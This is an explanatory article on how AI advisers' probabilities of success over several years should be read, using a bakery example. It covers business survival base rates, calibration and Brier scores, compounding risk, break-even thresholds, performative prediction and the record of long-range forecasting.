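# Stated Chances of Success: How AI Advisers Give Probabilities Over Several Years and How Users Should Read Them

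## What a stated chance of success claims

A success probability is the stated chance that, if a person takes a stated action, a defined good outcome will have happened by a stated date or will be true on that date. Surgeons give such numbers before an operation, and AI systems now give them when asked. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to leave a job to open a bakery, and it answers that there is "about a 35% chance" that in five years the shop will be open and paying the user what the job pays now. To understand what the assistant is claiming, the user has to know which outcome counts as success, on what date, after what action, what information the estimate uses, and which group of comparable businesses it is based on.

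People often bring such questions to AI systems. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) reports that more than half of adults in the United States and the United Kingdom have asked generative AI for financial advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, and found that in roughly 6% of them people wanted guidance on what to do in their own lives. Careers made up 26% of those guidance conversations and personal finance 11%. Claude's users are not a cross-section of the public, though. ChatGPT has many more users, and *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) lists "practical guidance" among its three most common kinds of use. United Nations University's summary of that study, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People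 Use ChatGPT*, gives the share as around 29%, but the category also includes tutoring and workout plans. All of these figures cover requests for advice, which is a broader category than requests for a percentage.

### What counts as success

The easiest outcome to look up is whether the shop is still in business. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 50.6% of the private-sector establishments that opened in March 2013 were operating five years later. That figure is a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs in a group of comparable cases. The group, which someone has to choose, is called the reference class.

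The right sector for a bakery depends on who does the baking and where customers eat. The Census Bureau's *2002 NAICS Definitions*, the official list of US industries, classes a shop that bakes from flour on the premises and sells bread to take home as a "retail bakery". Ask Kodiak's *Retail Bakeries*, a copy of the 2022 entry, places that category under manufacturing. A shop that sells bread someone else baked belongs to retail, and one where customers eat the cookies on the spot belongs to food services. The five-year survival rates were 57.7% for manufacturing, 58.3% for retail and 55.3% for food services (which here includes hotels and other accommodation), so the choice of sector changes the rate by at most three percentage points.

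Place can matter more. *Establishment Turnover in Utah* (Utah Department of Workforce Services, 2025) reports that only about 47.5% of the state's new firms remain active by year five. The year of opening matters less, at least recently. *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* (Rim, 2025) gives a five-year survival rate of 51.6% for US firms that opened in March 2019, which went through the pandemic.

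The counting rules affect all these figures. *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* (Grimoldby, 2026) explains that an establishment is usually a single location, and that its age is measured from the first quarter in which it reports employment. A baker who works alone is therefore not counted until she hires somebody. The Utah Department of Workforce Services adds that the data include only businesses that lasted to their first March, so the quickest failures are left out and the published survival rates are slightly too high. A business that closes because its owner retires is counted the same way as one that goes bankrupt.

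The assistant's sentence describes a harder goal, because the shop must also pay what the job pays now. The best evidence on pay comes from US tax records. *On the Nature of Entrepreneurship* (Bhandari, Kass and colleagues, 2024) compared people who had been self-employed for at least 12 of 16 years with employees of the same gender, education and skills. Roughly 57% of the self-employed earned less than their employed peers, and together they took home only 16% of the group's total income. Because a minority of owners earn a great deal, the average is still higher for the self-employed. *Tax data reveal rewards and risks of self-employment* (Horwich, 2025) reports that the mostly self-employed earned almost 60% more on average than employees did. A probability of success depends on how many people succeed, regardless of how much they earn, so the 57% figure is the relevant one for the baker.

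If 55% of such shops are still trading at year five, and 43% of the owners still in business earn at least as much as comparable employees, then about 24% pass both tests. For the assistant's 35% to be right at the same survival rate, about 63% of surviving owners would have to match their old pay. The 24% is only a rough estimate, because it combines figures from two different populations. The tax study covers people in every trade who stayed self-employed for many years, and under-reporting of income probably makes owners look poorer than they are. On the other hand, Horwich notes that people who enter self-employment had higher earlier wages than otherwise similar employees, so matching their own old salary is harder than matching a peer's. A user who is told 35% could still reasonably ask why this bakery's chances would be better than the rough estimate.

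A third possible meaning of "success" is being glad of the choice. For *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) set up a website where people who could not decide tossed a virtual coin, including 2,186 tosses over quitting a job and 893 over starting a business. The coin assigned people at random to change or to stay put, and many followed the result. Across all the decisions, those assigned to change were more likely to say later that they had decided correctly and would decide the same way again. For the important decisions, they were also happier after six months. However, the participants were volunteers who were already torn, many never answered the follow-up surveys, and six months is a tenth of the bakery's five years. The experiment also measures a difference between two groups, so it doesn't give a person's chance of being glad. But it gives some reason to think that being glad of a choice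 doesn't always depend on income, and that an owner who fails the assistant's test by earning two-thirds of her old salary may still not regret her decision.

### The date, the action and the information

The horizon is the time between a forecast and the date when someone can judge it. Of the private-sector businesses that opened in 2013, 79.6% survived one year, 50.6% survived five and 34.7% survived ten, so an adviser can make the same shop sound safe or risky by changing the date. Bhandari and colleagues found that most founders' businesses made a net loss in their first year, but that over a working life, the incomes of people who had tried self-employment rose more steeply than those of employees. Many owners who would fail a test of pay after one year would therefore pass it later. The phrase "in five years" can mean either reaching the old salary at some point within five years or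 earning it in the fifth year.

The action must also be specified. Opening a bakery with a partner and a year's savings differs from opening one on credit cards, and the assistant's 35% presumably assumes something between the two. That figure covers only what happens if the user opens the bakery. If she stays in her job, her employer may cut her pay or close, and the 35% doesn't measure that risk. To decide whether to go ahead, she also needs the break-even probability, which is the chance of success above which acting is better than not acting, given what she stands to gain and lose.

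The assistant's information comes from what the user typed, its training and any web search. It has not seen the lease. What the user types can matter a good deal. In the study behind MIT Sloan's announcement, economists gave two commercial models prompts written by 1,000 participants and simulated the lives of people who followed the advice. Prompts from people with low financial literacy led to about 4% less wealth at age 60 than prompts from people with high literacy, with the same income and asset returns. That study dealt with saving and investing, and nobody in it asked for odds, but the bakery figure depends on the user's account in the same way. If she leaves out that she ran a bakery for ten years, the 35% won't reflect that experience.

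### What the probability of a single event can mean

This bakery will open only once, and in five years it will either pass the test or fail it. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to interpret a probability such as 35%. The first is as a relative frequency in a well-defined set of cases, which here means that about 35 of every hundred shops like this one pass. The second is as a degree of belief, given the available evidence. Someone who believes the shop has a 35% chance of passing should consider $35 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it does.

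Frequencies can be counted, but the result depends on which cases count as "like this one". The bakery is a US food business, a new firm in Utah and a shop whose owner left an office job at forty, and each of these classes has its own rate. Degrees of belief apply even where no good class exists, but then it's harder to say what makes one belief better than another. Some philosophers and economists have doubted that unique events have probabilities at all. Others reply that every event is unique in some respect, so the question is always which class to use.

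In practice, good forecasters use both reference classes and the details of the case. Mellers and colleagues ran the Good Judgment Project, a team of thousands of volunteers that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. The project trained forecasters to consider several reference classes before the details of the case, and to average their estimates when they had more than one.

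Two competent advisers who follow that method can still disagree about the bakery. If one starts from Utah's 47.5% and the other from the national 55.3% for food services, they begin nearly eight points apart. If one then learns that a supermarket is about to open across the road, they may end at 25% and 40% without either having made a mistake. Whether the shop survives won't show which estimate was closer, because both allowed for either result. But an adviser who gives a higher chance to "trading and paying the old salary" than to "trading" has made a mistake, because every shop that does both is trading. An adviser who has never looked at a survival rate has been careless, whatever number they give.

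The word "about" also matters, because it indicates that the stated chance is approximate. When the researchers rounded the forecasts of the project's best performers, the "superforecasters", to the nearest ten percentage points, accuracy fell measurably. Small differences between probabilities can therefore carry information when skilled forecasters state them. But those forecasts were about geopolitical questions that could be settled within a four-year tournament, so the result doesn't justify an assistant in distinguishing 35% from 40% for a shop in its fifth year.

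### Judging an adviser by many forecasts

A single result can't settle which adviser was right, but a long run of forecasts can show who is better at forecasting. The most familiar test is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. About 70% of the things an adviser gives a 70% chance should happen. *Calibration*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, separates calibration from accuracy with two imaginary people. One picks between two options, is right 60% of the time and is always 60% confident. The other is right 90% of the time and is always 99% confident. Only the first is perfectly calibrated, but most people would rather take advice from the second.

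What the first person lacks is knowledge of which option will turn out right. A related shortcoming in an adviser is poor resolution. Resolution is how far a forecaster separates cases that turn out well from cases that turn out badly, rather than giving all of them the average. The Brier score takes in both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. A 60% forecast scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it does not. (Some authors add the squared error for the opposite outcome, which doubles every score, so scores from different publications may not compare.)

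The table gives invented forecasts by three advisers for the same ten business plans, of which four succeed.

| Plan | Outcome | Base-rate adviser | Discerning adviser | Overconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | 1 | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | 1 | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | 0 | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| 5 | 0 | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| 6 | 1 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 7 | 0 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
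| 8 | 0 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 9 | 0 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 10 | 0 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Brier score | | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The base-rate adviser gives every plan a 40% chance, and 40% of the plans succeed, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its forecasts don't help anyone choose between plans, because the owners of plan 1 and plan 10 hear the same number. The discerning adviser gives five plans a 60% chance, and three of them succeed. It gives the other five a 20% chance, and one succeeds. It is just as well calibrated, and its forecasts also separate the stronger group of plans from the weaker one.

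A standard identity splits the score into its parts:

Brier score = base-rate variance − resolution + calibration error

The base-rate variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for all three advisers, because they face the same plans. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's success rate and the overall 40%. It is zero for the base-rate adviser and 0.04 for the discerning one, whose groups succeed at 60% and 20%. The overconfident adviser sorts the plans in the same way and so also has a resolution of 0.04, but this is outweighed by a calibration error of 0.05, the average squared gap between the stated chance and the group's actual success rate. The overconfident adviser therefore scores slightly worse than the base-rate adviser. Yet a client who knew that this adviser's 90% means 60% could learn as much from the forecasts as from the discerning adviser's, whereas no correction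 could make the base-rate adviser's forecasts distinguish between plans, because they are all 40%.

An assistant that gives every would-be baker a survival rate is doing what the base-rate adviser does. The rate is still somewhat useful to a user who had assumed that nearly all bakeries succeed, but it doesn't tell her whether hers is one of the better ones, which is probably what she was asking. Ten cases are far too few to judge a real adviser, since a couple of lucky shops would change the order of the bottom row.

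### Three things a model may put a percentage on

A language model can attach a percentage to different kinds of claims. The percentage may be the model's confidence in an answer, such as 90% that the five-year survival rate for US retailers is about 58%, which someone can check today. It may be the chance of an event, such as 30% that the price of flour will rise by a tenth before next summer. Anyone can check that next summer, whatever the user decides, and many forecasters can score themselves on the same question. Or it may be the chance that the user's own plan will succeed, such as the 35% in the bakery example.

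Most research on model confidence concerns the correctness of answers. Among the AI Alignment Forum's posts on calibration, for example, one is about teaching GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to express uncertainty in words, and another is about whether language models can predict their own capabilities. Good results in this research don't carry over to forecasting the bakery's success. A model can have justifiably high confidence in the survival rate for food businesses and no information about whether this user can manage staff. Confidence in an answer is also easy to confuse with a chance of success in conversation. If the user asks "how sure are you?" and the assistant replies "80%", the 80% is verbalized confidence (a confidence level that a model states in its own output) in the estimate of 35%, and it does not raise the chance that the shop will be profitable.

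A forecast about a user's plan can influence whether she tries the plan, and so whether the forecast can be scored. If 35% discourages her from opening the bakery, there is no outcome to score it against. Any track record for such advice would come only from the people who went ahead, and they may have had better plans, or been harder to discourage, than those who gave up.

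## The arithmetic of chances over several years

To last five years, a bakery has to survive each one, so its chance of lasting that long is lower than its chance of surviving any single year. Suppose it has a 90% chance of getting through each year. Of 100 such bakeries, about 90 would remain after one year, 81 after two, 73 after three, 66 after four and 59 after five, so the chance of lasting five years is about 59%.

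### Compounding

The general formula starts from f, the risk of failing in a single year. If that risk stays the same and one year's result doesn't affect the next, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − f)^T, and therefore:

Chance of at least one failure in T years = 1 − (1 − f)^T

With a yearly risk of 10%, the chance of closing within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Readers can also convert a five-year chance into a yearly one. If the assistant's 35% referred only to staying open, the yearly chance would be the fifth root of 0.35, or about 81%. "81% a year" and "35% over five years" describe the same prospects, although the first sounds much better.

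But the 35% covers pay as well as survival, and pay doesn't compound in this way. A shop that closes normally stays closed, but one that pays badly in its second year may pay well in its fifth. So the formula applies only to the survival part of the assistant's claim. The 55.3% five-year survival rate for food services works out at about 89% a year, and the further drop from 55.3% to 35% comes from a single test of pay in year five.

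Small yearly differences grow over a long horizon. Axios (2025) lists West Virginia as having the highest five-year survival rate for new businesses of any state, 57.6%, and Washington the lowest, 41.1%. Those figures correspond to yearly survival rates of about 90% and 84%, so a difference of about six points a year grows to more than 16 points over five years.

Real businesses don't face the same risk every year. The table uses Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for accommodation and food services businesses that opened in March 2013. The last column shows how many would have been open if the yearly risk had been constant and the five-year total the same.

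| Year | Still open at the end of the year | Share of open businesses that closed during the year | Still open if the risk had been constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% | 17.5% | 88.8% |
| 2 | 72.5% | 12.1% | 78.9% |
| 3 | 65.6% | 9.5% | 70.1% |
| 4 | 60.3% | 8.1% | 62.3% |
| 5 | 55.3% | 8.3% | 55.3% |

The risk of closing is about twice as high in the first year as in the fifth. Compounding the first-year rate therefore gives a five-year survival rate of only 38% for these businesses, which is 17 percentage points too low. Assuming that the second five years are as hard as the first gives a ten-year survival rate of 31%, when the true figure was 38%. Because the risk is higher early on, a forecast made before opening also goes out of date quickly. Of the businesses still open after two years, 76% reached year five, so a baker who has got that far should ask for a new estimate.

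The overall risk of closure can fall over the years even if no single shop becomes safer. Suppose half of all bakeries have a 95% chance of surviving each year and the other half have a 75% chance, and that these chances never change. The weaker shops tend to close sooner, so the stronger ones make up a growing share of the survivors and the overall closure rate falls. About 51% of the shops last five years, but an adviser who averaged the two yearly chances to 85% and then compounded would get 44%. The same mistake is possible with a single bakery. If the assistant can't tell whether its yearly chance is 95% or 75%, it should work out the five-year chance for each case and then average the results, because averaging first makes the answer too low.

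### Common errors

People who don't compound yearly risks tend to add them, average them, or start from the figure for a short period and adjust it too little for a longer one. Averaging leaves the yearly figure unchanged however long the period. The table compares adding and averaging with the correct answer for five years.

| Yearly risk of closing | Correct five-year risk | Adding | Averaging |
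|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 10% | 41% | 50% | 10% |
| 19% | 65% | 95% | 19% |
| 25% | 76% | 125% | 25% |

Adding up the yearly risks works well when they are small and the period is short, which may be why people trust it. It fails for risks as high as those a new business faces, because it counts shops that closed in year two as closing again in year four.

*Understanding cumulative risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2009) reviews experiments on how people estimate risks that accumulate over time. In studies published in 1997, Doyle gave participants a yearly risk from contraceptive failure or natural disasters and asked about periods of up to 25 or 50 years. Half of the participants in the contraceptive problems, and a quarter in the disaster problems, didn't realise that the chance of escaping harm keeps falling as time passes. When asked about the chance of suffering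 the harm at least once, participants most often multiplied the yearly risk by the number of years, which gave some of them answers above 100%. Nobody used the correct method for that question. In McCloy and colleagues' own two experiments, answers improved when the wording helped people focus on the relevant cases. Giving frequencies instead of percentages made no reliable difference.

Experts do better, though not perfectly. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders. They used each person's five-year forecast to calculate 10-year and 25-year forecasts, first by compounding and then by adding. Compounding came closer to the forecasts people actually gave, missing by 8 percentage points on average, compared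 with 10 for adding. Most forecasters who gave a five-year chance of 10% or more raised it less for the longer periods than compounding would. That looks like anchoring on the first number, although it would also be reasonable if they expected the risk to fall. The comparison between the two rules is weaker than it seems, because about two-thirds of all the answers were zero, and a five-year forecast of zero leads to zero under either rule.

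A baker who asks an assistant for her one-year, three-year and five-year chances of staying open can check the answers for these errors. The chances should fall as the period gets longer, usually by less each year. If the assistant gives 90% for one year and 50% for five, either it added the yearly risks or it has some reason to expect the later years to be harder, and she can ask which it was.

### When a chance is high enough to act on

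A correct five-year probability still doesn't settle whether to open the shop. That depends on what the baker would gain from success and lose from failure. Let G be how much better off she would be after succeeding than if she had kept her job, and let L be how much worse off she would be after failing. With a success probability p, opening the shop is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero when:

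p > L / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If G is $60,000 and L is $40,000, it equals 40/100, or 40%. At a 35% chance, the expected result in thousands of dollars is 0.35 × 60 − 0.65 × 40 = −5, a loss of $5,000. At 45%, the expected result is a gain of $5,000. The assistant's 35% is therefore a reason not to open the bakery, though a figure ten points higher would be a reason to open it.

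The assistant's definition of success makes G harder to estimate than it looks. A shop that pays exactly what the job pays brings in no extra money, so the $60,000 must come from something else, such as higher earnings after year five or the value to her of running her own shop. Only she can judge how much that is worth. She may also judge the loss to be worse than its dollar amount. If losing $40,000 would mean losing her house, she may treat it as an $80,000 loss, which raises the break-even probability to 80/140, or 57%.

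The formula also assumes that every failure is equally bad. Suppose that 55% of such shops survive and 35% pass the assistant's full test. Then 20% are open but pay less than the old job, and 45% have closed. If the open shops that fail the test lose $10,000 each and the closed shops lose $40,000, the average result in thousands of dollars is 0.35 × 60 − 0.20 × 10 − 0.45 × 40 = 1, a gain of $1,000. The chance of success is still 35%, but the decision has changed because many of the failures are mild. A user can't do this calculation with only one percentage. She needs the chance of each outcome that would leave her in a clearly different position.

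Near the break-even point, a tiny change in the stated chance reverses the decision, so an adviser who knows the baker's threshold can easily steer her. An honest error there usually costs little. If the true chance is 41% and the assistant gives 39%, she passes up an expected gain of $1,000. But forecasts that are almost perfectly calibrated can still lead to the wrong decision every time. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a weather forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days and 49.99% on the other half. It rains on every day given 49.99% and on none of the others. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the stated chance is above 50% would be wrong every day, even though moving each forecast by 0.01 percentage points, to 50%, would make the forecaster calibrated.

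The baker may also know things that the assistant doesn't. Jessica Hullman, writing on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, points out that treating a calibrated forecast as correct is the best policy only for someone who has no other relevant information. If the baker has a supply contract with two local hotels and hasn't mentioned it, she should tell the assistant about it or adjust the 35% herself before comparing the figure with her threshold.

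### What a range adds

Suppose the assistant says "25–45%" instead of "about 35%". If the baker has to decide today and can learn nothing more, the range hardly matters. Her average result is linear in p, so an even chance that p is 25% or 45% gives the same average as a definite 35%. In both cases she expects to lose $5,000 by opening, so she should keep her job.

The range matters a lot if she can find out more before deciding. Say she could run a market stall for three months and learn whether the true chance is 25% or 45%. If it is 25%, she stays in her job and loses nothing. If it is 45%, she opens the shop and expects to gain $5,000. Before the trial both are equally likely, so the information is worth $2,500 on average, and the stall makes sense if it costs less than that. A real stall would give a less certain answer, so it would be worth less.

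With a range of 33–37%, the same trial would be worth nothing, because no result in that range would take her past 40%. With a range of 10–60%, it would be worth $10,000. The trial's value depends on whether the range crosses the user's threshold, and by how much. Two assistants that both give 35% as their best estimate can therefore support different next steps, one to drop the idea and the other to test it cheaply.

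### The chance if she stays

The baker can judge her 35% chance only by comparing it with her alternative. If all she cares about is earning at least her present salary in five years, she needs to know her chance of doing so without opening the bakery. If that chance is 75% in her current job, opening the bakery would cut it by 40 percentage points. If her employer is about to close the office and her chance of finding an equally good job is 25%, the bakery would raise it by ten points. The same comparison applies to medical treatment. If 70% of patients recover with a treatment and 65% of similar patients recover without it, the treatment adds only five points to the chance of recovery.

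The break-even formula accounts for this comparison as long as G and L measure the difference from staying. Suppose $20,000 of the baker's $40,000 loss is salary she would give up. If she is about to lose that salary anyway, staying is worth $20,000 less to her. A failed bakery would then leave her only $20,000 worse off than staying, and a successful one $80,000 better off instead of $60,000. The break-even probability drops to 20/100, or 20%, so a 35% forecast for the same bakery now favours opening it.

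Published success rates don't provide this comparison. The Bureau's survival figures cover only businesses that opened, so they leave out people who considered opening one and decided not to, who may have had worse prospects. Suppose 100 people are thinking about opening a bakery. Half are well prepared and have a 70% chance of lasting five years, and half are badly prepared and have a 30% chance. If 40 of the first group and 10 of the second go ahead, 31 of the 50 shops survive, or 62%, though the average chance across all 100 people was 50%. If an assistant quoted the 62% to a badly prepared person who was still deciding, the statistic would be accurate but more than double that person's own chance.

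Even a success rate for people exactly like her wouldn't measure the effect of opening the shop, which is the difference between how she would do with it and how she would do without it. Successful owners might have done just as well in a job. The tax data Horwich described give some reason to suspect this, since people who entered self-employment had already been earning more than similar employees. Levitt's experiment avoided the problem by using a coin toss to decide who was told to make a change. Nobody can run that experiment on most business plans, so an adviser usually has to estimate the outcome of not going ahead separately and say what the estimate assumes.

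### Forecasts that change the outcome

The calculations so far assume that the forecast doesn't change the bakery's chance of success. But a forecast about a person's plan can affect the result, even after she has decided to go ahead. A baker who hears 35% might work harder and keep a larger cash reserve, which would raise her chance. Or she might take the first bad quarter as proof that the assistant was right and close a shop that would have recovered. If her bank sees the same figure, it may refuse her a loan.

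Computer scientists call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes how a prediction may make itself inaccurate or become self-fulfilling. Traffic forecasts can make themselves inaccurate, because drivers who hear about a jam take another road. In markets, predictions can have either effect. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the examples of traders acting on models of stock prices and house prices responding to estimates from the property website Zillow.

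When the bank's decision depends on the forecast, there may be no single correct probability. Suppose the bakery has a 55% chance with a loan and 25% without one, and the bank lends only if the assistant's forecast is at least 40%. A forecast of 25% would be accurate because the bank would refuse the loan, and a forecast of 55% would also be accurate because the bank would lend. A cautious-sounding 35% would be wrong, because the bank would refuse and the chance would be 25%. A track record can't show which of the two accurate forecasts the assistant should have given, although the baker would clearly prefer 55%.

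The baker's own effort can create the opposite problem. Suppose that if she hears any figure below 50%, she takes a business course and her chance becomes 60%. If she hears 50% or more, she skips the course and her chance is 45%. No single number is right, because a forecast of 45% produces a 60% chance and a forecast of 60% produces a 45% chance. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) notes that school counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted probability falls below a cut-off, which creates a similar pattern.

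The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this kind of feedback makes accurate economic forecasting impossible in general. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes later scholars' reply that if the outcome changes smoothly as the forecast changes, some forecast will equal the outcome it causes. For example, suppose a better forecast attracts more help, so that the bakery's chance is 20% plus half the assistant's forecast. A forecast of 40% then produces a chance of 40%, whereas a forecast of 35% produces a chance of 37.5%.

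The baker who takes a course only if told her chance is below 50% doesn't react smoothly, so that reply doesn't cover her. Perdomo proves that calibration is still possible if the forecaster can randomise. An assistant could tell a random third of such users 49.9% and the rest 50%. The first group would take the course and succeed 60% of the time, while the second would skip it and succeed 45% of the time, for an average of 50%. Anyone who treated 49.9% and 50% as the same forecast would find it perfectly calibrated. It would also be nearly useless, because it would hide the most helpful fact available, that the course adds 15 points to the chance of success.

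Perdomo also shows that accuracy is a doubtful goal in these settings. In his example, the chance of the event is one point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher ones. A calibrated forecaster has to stay around 50%, which gives a Brier score of about 0.25, the worst available in this example. A forecaster who announces 0% brings the chance down to 1% and scores about 0.01. Perdomo concludes that predicting well in such cases means steering outcomes as well as matching them. But a better score doesn't help someone asking for advice if the adviser earned it by making her failure more certain. The example is deliberately extreme, and it doesn't show how strongly real users or banks react to a forecast. Still, it gives the baker a reason to ask what the adviser assumed about her loan and her preparation when it gave her 35%, and whether changing either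 would change the number.

### How many outcomes it takes to check an adviser

Perdomo's method finds calibrated forecasts by making forecasts, observing the results and correcting for the errors. Its error shrinks with the square root of the number of results, so halving the error takes about four times as many results. Checking whether an adviser is calibrated has the same difficulty, even when the forecasts don't affect the results.

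Suppose an adviser gives many plans a 60% chance of success, and plans of that kind actually succeed 70% of the time. How many results would someone need to discover the error? Two conventional standards are a 5% risk of a false alarm if the adviser is right (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the error if it is real (the power). With a claimed rate p₀ and a true rate p₁, the approximate number of cases is:

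n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the two standards. If the adviser states 60% and the true rate is 70%, the top line is (0.960 + 0.385)², or about 1.81. Dividing by 0.1² gives roughly 180 cases. The expected number of successes in 180 cases is 108 at the stated rate and 126 at the true rate. Luck typically moves the total by six or seven, so a gap of 18 is noticeable. With 20 cases, the expected totals are 12 and 14, and luck moves them by about two, so the error would usually go unnoticed.

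The bakery example gives almost the same answer. It takes about 183 cases to distinguish a claimed 35% chance from a true 45% chance. Because the baker's threshold is 40%, an error of that size would reverse her decision, yet even a hundred resolved forecasts might not provide good evidence of it. Detecting a five-point error, such as a claimed 35% when the true chance is 40%, takes about 730 cases.

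A human business adviser might never see 180 clients open shops after giving them all the same chance of success. A popular AI system could have that many such clients within days, but each result would still take five years, and by then its developer would probably have replaced the model. The problem is worse with longer forecasts, since some of the questions that Tetlock and colleagues studied dated from 1988 and nobody could score the full set until 2022.

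The figure of 180 also assumes that the cases are independent. Shops that open in the same year are not, because a recession or a jump in flour prices affects all of them at once. If the correlation between any two shops' results is only 0.05, then 180 shops from one year provide about as much information as 18 independent ones, and adding more shops from that year would never raise the equivalent above 20. Reaching the equivalent of 180 independent cases would take ten yearly groups of 180 shops. The last group would need five years to resolve, so the check would finish 14 years after the first shops opened. Even that is optimistic, because shops that open a year apart are exposed to most of the same events.

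One-year forecasts are much quicker to check, and an adviser who gets them badly wrong deserves less trust about year five. Good one-year results are weaker evidence that the adviser can be trusted about year five. They show that the adviser can recognise a shop that will close in its first year, but the baker also wants to know what the shop will pay in its fifth.

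## How human forecasts five to twenty-five years ahead turned out

Checking a forecast made years in advance requires writing down a probability at the time and scoring it when the date arrives. Few people have done both, and nearly all the results concern world politics.

### Why the record is thin

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser's review for the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, looks for scored forecasts of ten years or more and concludes that it is difficult to learn much of value from past exercises. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate "reliable" meant. Others are precise but hard to check. Researchers checking a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000 found figures for other years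 but not for 2000. Most forecasters gave no probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. Unless the forecasts are compared with those from a simple rule, a high success rate may only mean that the forecasters chose easy questions.

Open Philanthropy also paid for a new study of several hundred old forecasts, but that study had problems too. It treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, a 1978 forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990 counted as a failure because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. The actual figure for 1990 was 58.5%, which most readers would call a near miss. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

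Unlike most of those forecasts, the assistant's 35% for the bakery has both a number and a date. But it shares another weakness on Muehlhauser's list, because nobody has a plan to check it.

### Expert forecasts up to five years ahead

Muehlhauser thought that two projects led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock came closest to avoiding these problems. The older project ran for almost 20 years and led to the book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), it gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Collins says in *Expert Political judgment* that participants usually divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

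The book separates short-term forecasts, of one or two years, from long-term ones, mostly of three to five. In the scores that Open Philanthropy reproduces, the experts' stated probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average in the short term and 16 in the long term. Their forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes in the short term and 13% in the long term. Over three to five years, the forecasts of educated people working outside their own field accounted for just as much of the variation, and their stated probabilities were slightly closer to the actual frequencies than the experts' were.

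The experts' accuracy fell as their forecasts reached further ahead, but most of their weakness was already present at one or two years. Tetlock later wrote that expert accuracy in this research "declined toward chance five years out", and people often cite the book for that claim. Muehlhauser found the drop smaller than the claim had led him to expect.

The experts were also overconfident. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, a conference interview, Tetlock said that when experts were 85% confident, they were right roughly 65% or 70% of the time. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that simple rules predicting a continuation of the recent past outperformed the experts, and that more sophisticated statistical models did so by a wide margin. Collins also cites the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock may be too harsh on experts. Tetlock rejects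 the popular reading that experts are useless.

For a baker whose break-even probability is 40%, an error of 16 points in the assistant's 35% could easily reverse the decision.

### Forecasts of five, ten and twenty-five years

Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders from a small side project that asked about much longer periods. Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group counted as experts on the spread of nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group counted as experts on borders. The researchers had no test of knowledge, so they identified experts by how people described their own careers and, in 1997, by whether they said they had written about the subject.

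In each year the forecasters considered 21 possible nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries. For each one, they gave the chance that it would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out at least one test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers picked countries with a weapons programme, a past programme or the means to start one, and left out places like Iceland, where the answer was obvious. Only India and Pakistan, in 1998, and North Korea, in 2006, did both. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a region would break away from a country or a border between two countries would move. Nine of these ended in a change within 25 years.

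The table compares the forecasters' Brier scores with those of two simple rules. The no-change rule gives every event a 0% chance. The base-rate rule gives each event a chance equal to how often events of its kind happened over that period. Beating the base-rate rule is an achievement, because it has the unfair advantage of using frequencies that nobody could have known in advance.

| Questions | Horizon | Share that happened | No-change rule | Base-rate rule | Non-experts | Experts |
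|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

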